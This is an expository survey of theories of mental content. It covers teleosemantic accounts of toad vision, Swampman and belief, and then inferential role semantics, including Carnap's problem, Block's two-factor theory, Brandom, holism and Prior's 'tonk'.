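According to Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, Neander argues that content should help scientists explain how vision works. She doesn't rely on intuitions about which column is right. Theories of vision describe a series of processes that extract information from the retina, beginning with visible features. Saying that T5.2 cells represent a certain shape in motion fits this kind of explanation, but saying that they represent food doesn't explain why the red earthworm sets them off or why an upright strip does not.

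Collier objects that content should also explain behaviour. If someone looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella, we explain this by saying that he thinks it will rain, because taking an umbrella makes sense if it is going to rain. Likewise, a toad's snapping makes sense if there is food. Collier therefore replaces causes with correlations and concludes that the cells represent both the shape and the prey. On this view, a toad that snaps at a red earthworm is both right and wrong, which is awkward for a theory of determinate content. Besides, the history of toads already explains why snapping at such shapes is sensible, whether or not the toad represents food.

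Both sides accept Ewert's results, which show what the toad's cells respond to. The philosophers disagree about what an attribution of content has to explain, so the results can't settle the dispute. Scientists might not even need content to explain the toad's cells. Knoll (2015) argues in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science* that many processes in early perception are computations that scientists can explain without content. But human vision also starts with cells that respond to simple features, so Neander's account of the toad would be valuable even if it applied only where scientists find content useful.

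### Why the toad doesn't see the light

Light from the worm produces an image on the toad's retina before any cell in the tectum fires. Selection therefore favoured the toad's visual system for responding to the light and the image as well as to the worm. This is the distance problem again, and Neander's second condition is meant to solve it. The system responds to the worm by responding to the light, not the other way round, so by that condition the state represents the worm-like thing rather than the light.

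Fodor also appealed to an asymmetry, but his favours the image over the worm as the state's content, since the worm can cause the state only because the image can. Neander asks instead what each response was useful for, and responding to the image was useful because it was a way of responding to the worm. One might object that her condition also allows causes more distant than the worm, such as the rain that drives worms to the surface. Neander can reply that selection never favoured responding to rain, since worms that surfaced for other reasons were just as good to eat.

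Dretske's solution resembles Fodor's answer about tubas. It requires that a creature can always learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of stimulations covers everything that might trigger its state. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so each creature does have a complete list. The solution also excludes innate perceptual systems, which is a serious disadvantage if the toad's system is innate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Justin Garson nevertheless suggests that Neander should use a strategy like Dretske's, and Peter Schulte has defended another solution against Garson.

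Neander's condition also does not cover stimuli that no ancestor ever met, such as an unfamiliar shade of blue. She therefore adds that some systems have the function of producing *analogs*, states whose similarities and differences mirror those among the things they respond to. A state that lies between the states for two familiar shades then represents a shade between those two.

Mendelovici and Bourget argue that Neander's account doesn't fix a definite content. They imagine a system with five states for acceleration. Selection has given the first state the content of no acceleration, the second up to 1 m/s², and the fifth more than 5 m/s². The third and fourth states have never occurred. The boundary between their contents could be at 2 m/s² or at 4 m/s². Neander allows an analog to stretch or compress the similarities it mirrors, so the system's history is compatible with either.

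### Shea's variety of functions and relations

Nicholas Shea's theory, which he published in 2018 and calls "varitel semantics", doesn't assume that all representations get their contents from the same relation. It starts with what he calls *task functions*. A system has the task function of producing an outcome if

- it produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in varying circumstances; and
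- some process has stabilized this behaviour, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism itself alive.

In artefacts, intentional design can take the place of a stabilizing process. The contents of a system's inner states depend on the relations with the world that the system exploits to perform its tasks. Some of these relations are correlations, and others are *structural correspondences*, in which relations among the inner states match relations among things outside. The hippocampus of a rat contains cells that each fire when the rat is at a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. If the rat uses these patterns of activation to choose a route before setting out, its success depends on their correspondence to the layout of its surroundings, and so the patterns represent that layout. A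 single cell's correlation with a single place wouldn't explain how the rat plans a route.

Shea thinks functions and exploited relations occur together because evolution and learning tend to preserve systems that succeed under varying conditions, and a good way to succeed under such conditions is to compute with states that are reliably related to the world.

A state correlates with many things, but Shea counts only the correlations that directly explain the system's success. Suppose that catching food is a task function of the toad. The correlation between T5.2 cells and food directly explains its success, whereas the correlation with elongated moving things seems to explain it only because such things are often food. This favours Millikan's reading of those cells. But an earlier cell, such as TH3, contributes to the computation by signalling how far a shape extends across its path, and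 may represent exactly that. Papineau similarly holds that an edge detector represents edges because a later process uses its output to construct representations of whole objects. If this is right, a consumer-based theory can allow that some states represent the visible features that vision scientists describe.

Shea's cases include the rat's map, approximate representations of number, and cells in the prefrontal cortex that influence choices about colour or motion. He claims to have found what determines content in many central cases in cognitive science, but not to have explained conscious thoughts or ordinary beliefs. It is hard to see what task function a belief about the Middle Ages would have.

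### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a chance event in a swamp producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice nothing unusual. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so neither his heart nor any state of his brain has a function on the historical definition. Teleosemantics therefore implies that he has no beliefs or desires and doesn't perceive the people he is talking to, which most people find hard to accept.

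Other theories also imply that some of Swampman's thoughts would differ from Davidson's. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, because it wasn't his, and on Putnam's view he can't think about water until he has had some contact with it. But this doesn't make it any easier to believe that he fails to see a red square in front of him.

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with another story. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. The gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to do anything, but people want to say that it is. Dretske thinks that our judgement about Swampman is mistaken in the same way. One could accept this about gauges and still hesitate about minds. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, then Swampman has conscious experiences, and it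 presumably seems to him that something is red, which is difficult to separate from representing something as red. Dretske answers that consciousness itself depends on representation, so Swampman has no experiences. Papineau instead denies that the conscious character of a state gives it its content, which would allow Swampman to have experiences that represent nothing.

Millikan and Neander question whether intuitions about Swampman matter. Their theories are about what representation is in the creatures that actually have it, just as chemistry is about what water is. A liquid on Twin Earth that looks and tastes like water isn't water, and similarly a creature that seems to think may not be thinking. This comparison shows that intuitions about Swampman could be wrong, but not that they are. All known thinkers have both a history of selection and a certain brain organization, so examining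 them doesn't by itself reveal which of the two makes their states represent things.

Fodor's appeal to causal powers would put Swampman's thoughts in the same class as Davidson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that biologists don't classify things by their causal powers. Doing so would count Swampman's kidneys as kidneys but exclude those of many patients on dialysis.

Shea's theory makes the result less extreme. Swampman has no task functions when he first appears, but he soon learns from feedback and stays alive partly because of what he does, and his states then acquire contents. It is still odd that he doesn't count as seeing a tree when he first steps around it successfully, but does when he takes a similar step a few weeks later.

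### A garden wall

Teleosemantics works best for states like those of a thermostat. The metal strip inside it bends as the temperature changes, and its function is to take a certain shape in response to a certain temperature. If the room is warm but the strip has the shape for cold, the thermostat has malfunctioned. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, a short summary of his book, accepts roughly this account of human perception, but gives an example to show that it doesn't extend to belief. Sally has good reason to think that her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow, and she believes that it will, but the wall collapses during the night. Her belief is false, although every part of her mind has worked as it should. The wall's standing tomorrow also couldn't have caused what she believes today.

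Williams gives a parallel example about desire. Harry wants world peace but doesn't get it because his influence is limited, not because anything has malfunctioned.

Papineau can reply that a state may fail to perform its function without malfunctioning, as sperm do. Suppose Sally has arranged to hang a trellis on the wall. On his theory, the function of her belief that the wall is there is to make her behave in a way that suits its being there. When the wall falls, the belief fails to do this, however well she reasoned. A false belief may also lead to success by luck. In one of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. It gets water, but its belief hasn't performed its own function of fitting the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

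This gives the right verdict on Sally, provided that desires already have contents. Papineau explains a desire's content by the effect for which selection or learning favoured the desire. A desire is for food because its function is to get food, and if it combines with a belief to send someone to the fridge, the belief is true if there is food in the fridge. In practice, several beliefs guide every action, including beliefs about where the fridge is. Papineau proposes to work out the conditions of success for whole sets of beliefs and then compare the sets that share a member. Even if all the beliefs guiding an action are true, it may fail for a reason the agent has never thought about.

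Harry's case is harder for Papineau to explain than Sally's, because no desire for world peace has ever spread by producing world peace. A desire for a sunny day can't even produce one. Papineau could say that simple desires and beliefs give contents to the concepts in them, and that people recombine these concepts in new thoughts. But he would then need to explain why the desire for food gets its content as a whole while the desire for peace gets its content from the concepts in it.

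Millikan's answer relies on what she calls "derived proper functions" (Millikan 1989), which new things inherit from the mechanisms that make them. An octopus may produce a skin pattern that no octopus has produced before. The pattern has the function of hiding the octopus against the seabed around it, because the mechanism that made the pattern has the function of producing camouflage. In the same way, a mechanism that evolved for learning to recognize animals can give someone a concept of a species that her ancestors never encountered.

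It is less clear which mechanism could give someone a concept of democracy, or what counted as success when that mechanism evolved. Quarks pose a different problem because they are everywhere, so no ancestor can have benefited from responding to their presence rather than their absence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers sophisticated concepts the most serious objection to teleosemantics, but notes that other naturalistic theories haven't explained them either. Williams describes the hope of explaining them as a bet on finding a more sophisticated version of the theory, and he doesn't make that bet himself.

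## Content from inference

Symbols like AND and NOT are hard cases for theories based on information or biological function, but they are the easiest cases for *inferentialism*, the view that a concept's content depends on its inferential role. (This view is also called inferential role semantics or conceptual role semantics.) A concept's inferential role is the pattern of transitions by which a thinker arrives at thoughts containing the concept and moves on from them. Many inferentialists use "inference" broadly. Chalmers, for instance, includes the steps from seeing something to believing it and from a belief and a desire to an intention.

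### How the rules for "and" fix its truth table

Logicians distinguish introduction rules, which lead to sentences containing a symbol, from elimination rules, which lead away from them. AND has one introduction rule and two elimination rules:

- From P and Q, infer P AND Q.
- From P AND Q, infer P.
- From P AND Q, infer Q.

Suppose that these rules preserve truth, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. There are four cases to consider.

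1. P and Q are both true. The introduction rule leads from them to P AND Q, so P AND Q must be true.
2. P is true and Q is false. If P AND Q were true, the last rule would lead from a truth to the falsehood Q. So P AND Q must be false.
3. P is false and Q is true. If P AND Q were true, the second rule would lead from a truth to the falsehood P. So P AND Q must be false.
4. P and Q are both false. Either elimination rule would lead from P AND Q to a falsehood, so P AND Q must be false.

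This is the truth table of "and", and no other table fits the rules. So the argument derives a truth-condition from a pattern of inference, at least for one symbol. But it assumes that P and Q are already true or false, so they must have got their truth-conditions in some other way. It also assumes that the rules preserve truth, which doesn't follow from the fact that someone uses them. For example, Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk" as an objection to inferentialism, and no meaning for "tonk" would make all its rules preserve truth.

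### Carnap's problem

In 1943 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed that the usual rules for "or" and "not" don't fix their truth tables in the same way. The rules for OR are:

- From P, infer P OR Q.
- From Q, infer P OR Q.
- If C follows from P, and C also follows from Q, then C follows from P OR Q.

The first two rules make P OR Q true whenever P or Q is true. P OR Q should be false in the remaining case, where both are false, but this doesn't follow even if all the inferences that classical logic allows preserve truth.

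Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016), in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*, give a typical counterexample. It is an interpretation that makes a sentence true if it is a tautology, like "It is raining or it is not raining", and false otherwise. Only tautologies follow from tautologies, so no classical inference leads from truth to falsehood. But "It is raining" and "It is not raining" are both false, while the sentence that joins them with "or" is true. A second deviant interpretation makes every sentence true, so no inference can lead to a falsehood there either.

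| Sentence | Usual interpretation, on a rainy day | Only tautologies are true | Every sentence is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | True | False | True |
| It is not raining | False | False | True |
| It is raining or it is not raining | True | True | True |
| It is raining and it is not raining | False | False | True |

"And" has its normal truth table in every column. "Or" deviates from its normal table in the third column, and "not" deviates in the third and fourth. So even someone who reasoned perfectly by the classical rules would make inferences compatible with these deviant interpretations.

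Bonnay and Westerståhl exclude the deviant interpretations with two general assumptions about language. The first is compositionality, which in this setting means that the truth value of a compound sentence depends only on the truth values of its parts. The second is that at least one sentence is false. The missing parts of the truth tables then follow:

- P follows from P OR P. So if P is false, P OR P is false, and by compositionality any two false sentences joined by OR make a false sentence.
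- Every sentence follows from P AND NOT P, and at least one sentence is false, so P AND NOT P is false. Its negation is a tautology and therefore true. By compositionality, the negation of any false sentence is true.
- If P and NOT P were both true, every sentence would be true, since every sentence follows from them. So the negation of a true sentence is false.

They defend compositionality as the best explanation of how people can learn a language with indefinitely many sentences. Murzi and Topey, in *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, object that inferentialists can't use this repair, because they claim that the use of a logical symbol fixes its interpretation without other facts about meaning. Murzi and Topey instead require each rule to preserve satisfaction in every interpretation separately, where an interpretation satisfies "C follows from P" if it makes P false or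 C true. Suppose P and Q are both false. Then "P follows from P" and "P follows from Q" are both satisfied, so by the third rule for OR, "P follows from P OR Q" must be satisfied too. Since P is false, P OR Q must be false.

This repair also requires a particular connection between the rules and truth, which an inferentialist has to justify. The observation that thinkers infer some sentences from others does not establish that connection.

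### From Carnap to Brandom

Carnap published an inferentialist theory in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), where the relevant role of an expression lies in the formal rules of its language. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars first wrote on the subject in 1953, in reply to Carnap, and took a wider view. He included "material" inferences, which depend on nonlogical words, such as the inference from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, Sellars also recognized "language-entry" moves, from perception to words, and "language-departure" moves, from words to action.

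Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use also influenced the tradition, but "abracadabra" has a use and no meaning. Inferentialists concentrate on use in reasoning, which can also distinguish expressions that carry the same information. For example, someone may believe that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does, although they are the same substance, because she infers different things from the two expressions.

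Later inferentialists disagreed about how to describe such differences. Gilbert Harman included relations to things outside the thinker. On his view, a concept is the concept of red partly because of its role in perceiving red objects, and a concept is the concept of danger partly because of how it affects action. In 1977, Hartry Field used probabilities, so that two sentences A and B have the same role for a thinker if P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every sentence C. For example, given "This came from the salt cellar", someone might assign a probability of 0.99 to "This is table salt" but only 0.2 to "This is sodium chloride", so the two sentences have different roles for her.

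In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), Ned Block doubts that Field's definition captures all the relevant reasoning, because changes in probability don't explain how people think of a new hypothesis in the first place. He defines the role of a symbol by its causes and effects in reasoning and decision-making, between sensory input and behaviour, and leaves out effects that have nothing to do with thinking. For example, suppose someone has IF FELIX IS A CAT, FELIX IS AN ANIMAL in her head. When she also accepts FELIX IS A CAT, she tends to accept FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. When she wonders whether Felix is an animal, she tends to check whether he is a cat.

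Christopher Peacocke selects a smaller set of inferences. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he explains possession of a concept in terms of the transitions that a thinker finds "primitively compelling". For "and", these are the transitions in the introduction and elimination rules. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom appeals to social norms instead of psychological tendencies. He asks what a speaker commits herself to when she makes a claim, and what entitles her to make it.

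### Four choices

Inferentialists can identify a content with an inferential role, or say that the role determines a content of some other kind. Chalmers reports that Block, Field and Harman treat inferential role and truth-conditions as two kinds of content and don't try to derive one from the other. Paul Horwich thinks there is little left to derive, because he is a deflationist about truth and holds that the schema "the proposition that p is true if and only if p" is all there is to truth.

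To get from roles to reference, Peacocke adds a *determination theory*, which explains how the conditions for possessing a concept fix what it refers to. For example, "and" refers to the truth function that makes the primitively compelling inferences preserve truth. The assumption that the derivation for AND needed thus becomes a principle about how reference works. This can explain truth-conditions in general only if the thinker also has some thoughts that are already about the world. According to Chalmers, Peacocke relies on perceptual contents that don't come from inference.

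Inferentialists also disagree about whether the relevant role consists of the inferences a thinker is disposed to make or those she ought to make. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, illustrates the difficulty with a version of Saul Kripke's example of a person who says that 57 + 65 = 5. She may be adding and have made a mistake, or she may mean by "+" a function that agrees with addition except for these two numbers, in which case her answer is right. Her disposition to answer "5" is the same in both cases. One could add her dispositions to correct herself, but these might also be the same. Another suggestion is to idealize, as physicists do when they ignore friction, but the theorist must then say which of the person's dispositions to ignore without relying on what that person means.

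Norms avoid this difficulty, since a norm can require an answer that nobody is disposed to give, but the theorist must then explain where the norms come from. The choice between norms and dispositions also matters for psychology, as Field's theory shows. Harman calculated that a thinker who updated her beliefs on thirty pieces of evidence in Field's way would need about a billion conditional probabilities. No one reasons like that, but a theory that sticks closely to actual reasoning may have to include the gambler's fallacy in the role of PROBABLE.

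Theories also differ over whether every inference helps determine a concept's content or only a privileged few do. If every inference counts, then two people have different TIGER concepts when only one of them infers DANGEROUS from TIGER. This holism threatens to imply that no two people share any concept. Finally, a concept's role can include only what happens inside the thinker, or also its relations to the things she perceives and acts on. Block calls these "short-arm" and "long-arm" roles.

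### Block's two factors

Block thinks that short-arm roles capture only part of meaning. Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar each stand beside a swimming pool with their trousers on fire. Each has a thought he would express as "Water puts out fires", and each jumps in. Their thoughts are about different liquids, but it would be strange if psychologists needed different explanations for the two jumps. Block's theory has an internal factor, which is the inferential role that the thoughts share, and an external factor, which covers their differing reference and truth-conditions.

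Meanings can also differ in the first factor only. When Block says "I am in danger of being run over", his sentence has the same truth-condition as "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". But if he believed he was Napoleon, only the first thought would make him leap out of the way. The theory leaves open what determines the external factor, so it could be combined with a causal or informational theory of that factor.

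This division gives Block an answer to Fodor's complaint that theories of this kind confuse words with things. Fodor imagined someone proposing that the question "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" means the same as an instruction to look up a certain sentence in the New York Public Library. The question would then not be about Napoleon. Block agrees that rules for manipulating symbols can't connect anyone with Napoleon, and says the external factor makes that connection.

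Harman's long-arm roles would make the second factor unnecessary. But suppose someone from Earth lands in a lake on Twin Earth, doesn't notice the difference, and reports that she is surrounded by water. Her perceptions and actions now involve XYZ, so the long-arm role of her word "water" seems to make the report true. Harman avoids this result by counting only the normal context in which she uses the word. He also lets experts' knowledge contribute to the role of "elm" for people who can't tell elms from beeches. Block replies that Harman has built a theory of reference into his notion of a role. Separating the part of the role outside the skin from the part inside gives the two factors again, so Harman and Block may disagree only about how to count them.

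Block lists eight things that a theory of meaning for psychology should explain, and admits that he chose them "to flatter the theory I have in mind":

- how meaning is related to reference and truth;
- what makes some expressions meaningful;
- why the same mark can mean different things in different systems;
- how the meaning of a sentence depends on its words;
- how a brain can grasp meanings, and how this can affect what the brain does;
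- how the meanings of thoughts differ from those of written words, which need a reader;
- how meaning is connected with learning, knowing and using a word;
- why different aspects of meaning matter for reference and for explaining behaviour.

He claims that no other theory he knows of could meet them all. On the second item, he says that "cat" differs from "glurg" because it has a suitable role in people's thinking. Saying that "cat" contributes to truth-conditions would only raise the question of why it does.

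Fodor had argued that people learn a word by forming a hypothesis that defines it in terms they already have. Since most words have no such definitions, he concluded that the language of thought must already contain a matching symbol for almost every word, which would make even ZIPPER innate. Block answers that learning needn't involve definitions. When he first studied physics, he never learned to define "energy", "momentum" and "mass" in terms he already had. He learned how the new terms were related to one another and how to get the right numbers. This seems true to how students learn, and it explains why proper use of a word is evidence that someone knows its meaning.

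Block doesn't claim to have a finished theory. He says the crucial question is when two roles count as the same, and he suspects psychologists will have to settle for degrees of similarity.

### What keeps the factors together?

In 1992 Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked why the two factors shouldn't combine in absurd ways, so that a sentence could have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Someone might accept the sentence after looking at a pond and conclude that the pond isn't colourless, yet her thought would be true because 3 is prime, whatever the water's colour.

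In his 1998 article, Block replies that inferentialism doesn't imply any view about which roles can go with which truth-conditions. Anyone who accepts that there are roles and truth-conditions can ask which can go together, whether or not she considers both parts of meaning. This is fair, but some rival theorists can say more in answer. A teleosemanticist like Papineau, for example, derives a belief's truth-condition from the conditions under which acting on it succeeds, so the belief's effects on action and its truth-condition can't vary independently.

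Block gives a better reply in his earlier article, where he argues that a symbol's internal role determines what *kind* of relation fixes its reference, but not the reference itself. Kripke asked people to imagine that Moses did none of the things described in the Bible. They conclude that Moses wouldn't have done those things, not that he wouldn't have existed. According to Block, this fact about how they reason with the name makes "Moses" refer to whoever stands in the right causal relation to their use of it, even if the descriptions they associate with him are false. If WATER works in a similar way, it refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. It can't introduce the number 3 into a thought's truth-condition on any planet, because numbers don't cause anything.

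The reply connects the factors only if people's judgements about imaginary cases settle how their symbols refer. But these judgements are themselves inferences, so something must connect them with reference, perhaps a principle that a symbol refers to whatever makes the basic inferences involving it correct. Peacocke's determination theory includes such a principle, but Block's two-factor theory, as he states it, doesn't.

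### Brandom on commitments and reference

Brandom avoids the problem of matching two factors by making only one of them basic. He starts from the practice of giving and asking for reasons. A person who asserts something undertakes a *commitment*, which she can use as a reason for further claims and which others can ask her to justify. If she has adequate reasons, she also has an *entitlement* to the commitment. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, sets out the three relations between claims that Brandom defines in these terms:

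- An inference preserves commitment if nobody can be committed to the premises without being committed to the conclusion. Someone who claims that the whole square is red is committed to its being coloured.
- An inference preserves entitlement if nobody can be entitled to the premises without being entitled to the conclusion. A falling barometer may entitle someone to predict rain, if nothing counts against it, although she isn't obliged to make the prediction.
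- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with the claims that the whole square is red and that the whole square is green.

Brandom holds that a claim's content depends on its inferential relations to other claims. He therefore says that p entails q because nobody can be committed to p without being committed to q. Most philosophers would reverse the explanation and say that a person committed to p is committed to q because p entails q.

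Brandom explains talk of reference by the way people keep track of one another's commitments. Suppose Mary says, "The author of *De Anima* was born in Athens." Tom, who knows that Aristotle wrote *De Anima*, can report that Mary believes *of Aristotle* that he was born in Athens, even if she has never heard the name. His report attributes to Mary a commitment about the author's birthplace. It also expresses his own commitment that the author is Aristotle, which allows him to replace one expression with the other. Brandom thinks that when Tom says what Mary's belief is about, he is distinguishing her commitments from his own, and not also describing some further relation between her mind and Aristotle.

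Tom also knows that Aristotle was born in Stagira. He treats Mary's claim as false by attributing to her a commitment that he doesn't share. The theory can thus explain how people treat each other as mistaken, but it is less clear whether it explains what being mistaken is, since Tom could be wrong too. Fodor and Lepore make a similar point in *Brandom's Burdens*. Brandom counts the inference from lightning to thunder among those that give the two concepts their content, but thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, whatever a community permits its members to infer.

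Laurier also questions how normative Brandom's basic terms are. Brandom compares commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission. Laurier objects that an obligation to do something implies permission to do it, whereas people are often committed to claims they aren't entitled to make. He adds that the first relation requires only that one commitment necessarily bring another with it, not that it be a reason for the other, which an account of giving reasons seems to need.

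Even if Brandom can clarify these terms, his aim differs from Dretske's and Millikan's. Fodor and Lepore point out that he explains representation by what people know how to do with concepts, and that this know-how already involves intentionality. To intend to put a ball through a hoop, for instance, a person has to know what would count as succeeding. Brandom stays neutral on whether anyone can explain such abilities in physical terms.

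## Which inferences fix a content

Almost anyone who thinks that Tom is a bachelor will infer that he is unmarried, and some people will also infer that he is untidy. The inference to UNMARRIED seems to belong to the meaning of BACHELOR, while the inference to UNTIDY seems only to reflect an opinion about bachelors. Chalmers uses this example to show that inferentialists have to explain the difference. They can't simply reply that BACHELOR means "unmarried man", because on their view the concept gets its meaning from the inferences.

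Fodor and Lepore argue that she has no good explanation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If inferentialism is true, then either all the inferences a thinker makes with a concept help to fix its content, or only some of them do.
2. If all of them do, two people who differ in any belief share no concepts.
3. People with different beliefs often share concepts.
4. If only some inferences fix content, they must be the *analytic* ones, which are valid because of the meanings of the expressions in them.
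5. There is no principled distinction between analytic inferences and the rest.

So inferentialism is false.

### If every inference counts

Suppose that Ann infers UNTIDY from BACHELOR and Ben doesn't. For a holist, they have different BACHELOR and UNTIDY concepts, because the inference is part of the role of both, and they also differ in every concept that they connect with these two. On this view, when Ben says that bachelors aren't untidy, he isn't denying what Ann believes. Fodor and Lepore argue in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* that Ann could never come to agree with Ben by changing her mind, because the belief she gave up would differ in content from the one she now rejects.

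If every inference a person is ready to draw helps fix her concepts, even simple reasoning becomes suspect. Suppose Ann believes that if Tom is a bachelor then he is untidy, learns that he is a bachelor, and concludes that he is untidy. Accepting this conclusion changes what she is ready to infer about Tom, and so changes the concepts in her premises. Fodor says in *Having Concepts* that her inference would then be a fallacy of ambiguity.

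Some holists accept that changing one's beliefs is the same as changing one's meanings. Block (1998) reports in *Holism* that others replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. They can say that Ann's and Ben's concepts are similar because both infer UNMARRIED and MAN from BACHELOR. But this comparison assumes that Ann and Ben share the concepts UNMARRIED and MAN, which holism also denies.

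A two-factor theorist like Block can say that Ann and Ben disagree because their thoughts are about the same men and can't both be true, even though the thoughts have different inferential roles. That seems a good account of disagreement. But on this account something other than inferential role fixes what the thoughts are about, so an inferentialist who wants roles to determine truth-conditions can't use it.

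### Quine's objection

Quine attacked the notion of analyticity in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). "No bachelor is married" looks analytic because replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" turns it into a truth of logic. But this works only if the two expressions are synonyms, and Quine could find no account of synonymy that didn't rely on analyticity or an equally obscure notion. He also held that people could give up any belief if they had enough reason from experience. Some theorists had even proposed abandoning the logical law "P or not P" to simplify quantum mechanics.

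Fodor agrees with Quine's conclusion but distrusts arguments that something isn't so because people can't tell that it is. He asks instead what could make an inference analytic. The inference from BACHELOR to UNMARRIED might be analytic because UNMARRIED is literally a part of BACHELOR, but he knows of no independent evidence that it is. It might be analytic by stipulation, but it is hard to see who could have made a stipulation about a concept, or when. The world also seems to help make even supposedly analytic sentences true. For example, "copper is a metal" is true partly because copper is a metal.

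Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, adds that even if the analytic/synthetic distinction is sound, there are too few analytic inferences to fix a concept's content. It is analytic that cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and that dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. If someone swaps CAT with DOG and KITTEN with PUPPY, the pattern of inferences stays the same, so these inferences can't make CAT mean "cat" and not "dog". The inferentialist could include what dogs look like in the role of DOG, but would then have to explain why their looks count and their barking doesn't.

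Defenders of inferentialism have a good reply to Quine's part of the argument. In *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?* (1993), Paul Boghossian argues that anyone who believes in facts about meaning must also believe in analytic inferences. If there are facts about what expressions mean, there are facts about whether two expressions mean the same, and when they do, the inference from one to the other is valid because of their meanings. Fodor and Lepore had noticed this themselves. They imagined a speaker who has learned to utter two words, "dog" and "shmog", in response to exactly the same stimuli. A behaviourist theory would count the words as synonyms, which would make "Whatever is a dog is a shmog" analytic. Fodor's causal theory has similar consequences, so analytic inferences can't be a problem for inferentialists alone.

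Boghossian also denies that the inferences that fix content must be analytic. Suppose a theory says that nobody means "dog" by DOG unless she is prepared to infer ANIMAL from it. It follows that she must treat the inference as valid, but not that it is valid, still less that meaning makes it so. Fodor and Lepore answered that by "analytic" they meant an inference that a person must accept to mean what she does, and that Quine had shown there are none. But as Boghossian points out, to say that there are no such inferences is already to deny inferentialism, so no further argument about analyticity is needed.

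The inferentialist still has to say which inferences count. Choosing the analytic ones would be circular, because analytic inferences are those valid in virtue of meaning, which is what the inferentialist is trying to explain. Chalmers thinks Quine's arguments fail, and he calls the inference to UNMARRIED *a priori*, meaning roughly that a thinker can justify it without evidence from experience. But he concedes that he can't use this notion to explain content if an inference is a priori because of its content.

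### Brown cows

Fodor and Lepore also argue from compositionality. If the meaning of a phrase depends only on its structure and the meanings of its parts, the meanings of BROWN and COW, together with the phrase's structure, should fix the meaning of BROWN COW. But someone who thinks brown cows are dangerous infers DANGEROUS from BROWN COW, though she may not infer it from BROWN or from COW. If her inferential roles don't combine as meanings do, meanings aren't inferential roles.

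They also apply the argument to Field's theory, which defines roles by probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben each believe that their district contains 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, and that ten of the cows are brown.

| Probability of being dangerous | For Ann | For Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Given that it is a cow | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Given that it is brown | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Given that it is a brown cow | 0.9 | 0 |

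Ann thinks that nine of the brown cows are dangerous and that no other cow or brown thing is. Ben thinks that nine white cows and nine brown dogs are dangerous instead. They agree on the probability that a cow is dangerous and the probability that a brown thing is dangerous, but not on the probability that a brown cow is dangerous, so the first two probabilities can't determine the third.

Block replies that these numbers are only a small part of the roles in question. On Field's theory, the role of "This cow is dangerous" includes its probability given every other sentence, including "This is brown". Given "This is brown", its probability is already 0.9 for Ann and 0 for Ben. More generally, a holist can include the inference to "dangerous if brown" in the role of COW, and the role of BROWN COW then follows from the roles of its parts. Fodor and Lepore object that this would make "Brown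 cows are dangerous" analytic for Ann, an idea they call "perfectly mad". Block answers that they are only expressing their disbelief in holism, which is the view in dispute.

Block's reply shows that holistic roles satisfy the formal definition of compositionality, but only in a fairly trivial way. He treats a word's role as built from the roles of all the sentences containing it, so the role of COW already includes the role of every sentence about brown cows. This doesn't explain how someone works out what a new phrase means. Block accepts that a separate psychological theory would have to explain that, and says that other theories of meaning need such a supplement too.

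An inferentialist can explain compositionality more easily by counting only some inferences as part of meaning. BROWN COW then inherits the inference to ANIMAL from COW and the inference to NOT GREEN from BROWN, while the inference to DANGEROUS isn't part of any meaning. Fodor and Lepore agree that such a theory would be compositional. They also allow that compositionality alone guarantees the inference from BROWN COW to BROWN, because BROWN is a part of the phrase. But ANIMAL isn't visibly a part of COW, so compositionality gives no reason to treat COW's link with ANIMAL differently from its link with "dangerous if brown".

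Fodor later extended the argument to theories on which having a concept involves recognizing examples. Blue things are easiest to recognize in daylight and things that fly at night are easiest to recognize at night, so someone might be good at recognizing both but very bad at recognizing a night-flying bluebird. This version seems less worrying, because she can understand the phrase "night-flying bluebird" by knowing that it applies to any bluebird that flies at night, even if she can't spot one.

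### Tonk

Even a clearly marked set of inferences may fail to give a symbol any content. Prior's "tonk", from 1960, has one of the rules for "or" and one of the rules for "and":

- From P, infer P TONK Q.
- From P TONK Q, infer Q.

From "Snow is white", a thinker can infer "Snow is white TONK the moon is made of cheese", and from that, that the moon is made of cheese. The rules for TONK therefore allow her to infer any sentence from any other.

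Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that the rules for a new symbol must be *conservative*. They mustn't let anyone get from premises without the symbol to a conclusion without it, unless the older rules already allowed this. TONK fails this test, but AND passes, because someone who goes from P and Q to P AND Q can only get back P and Q, which she already had.

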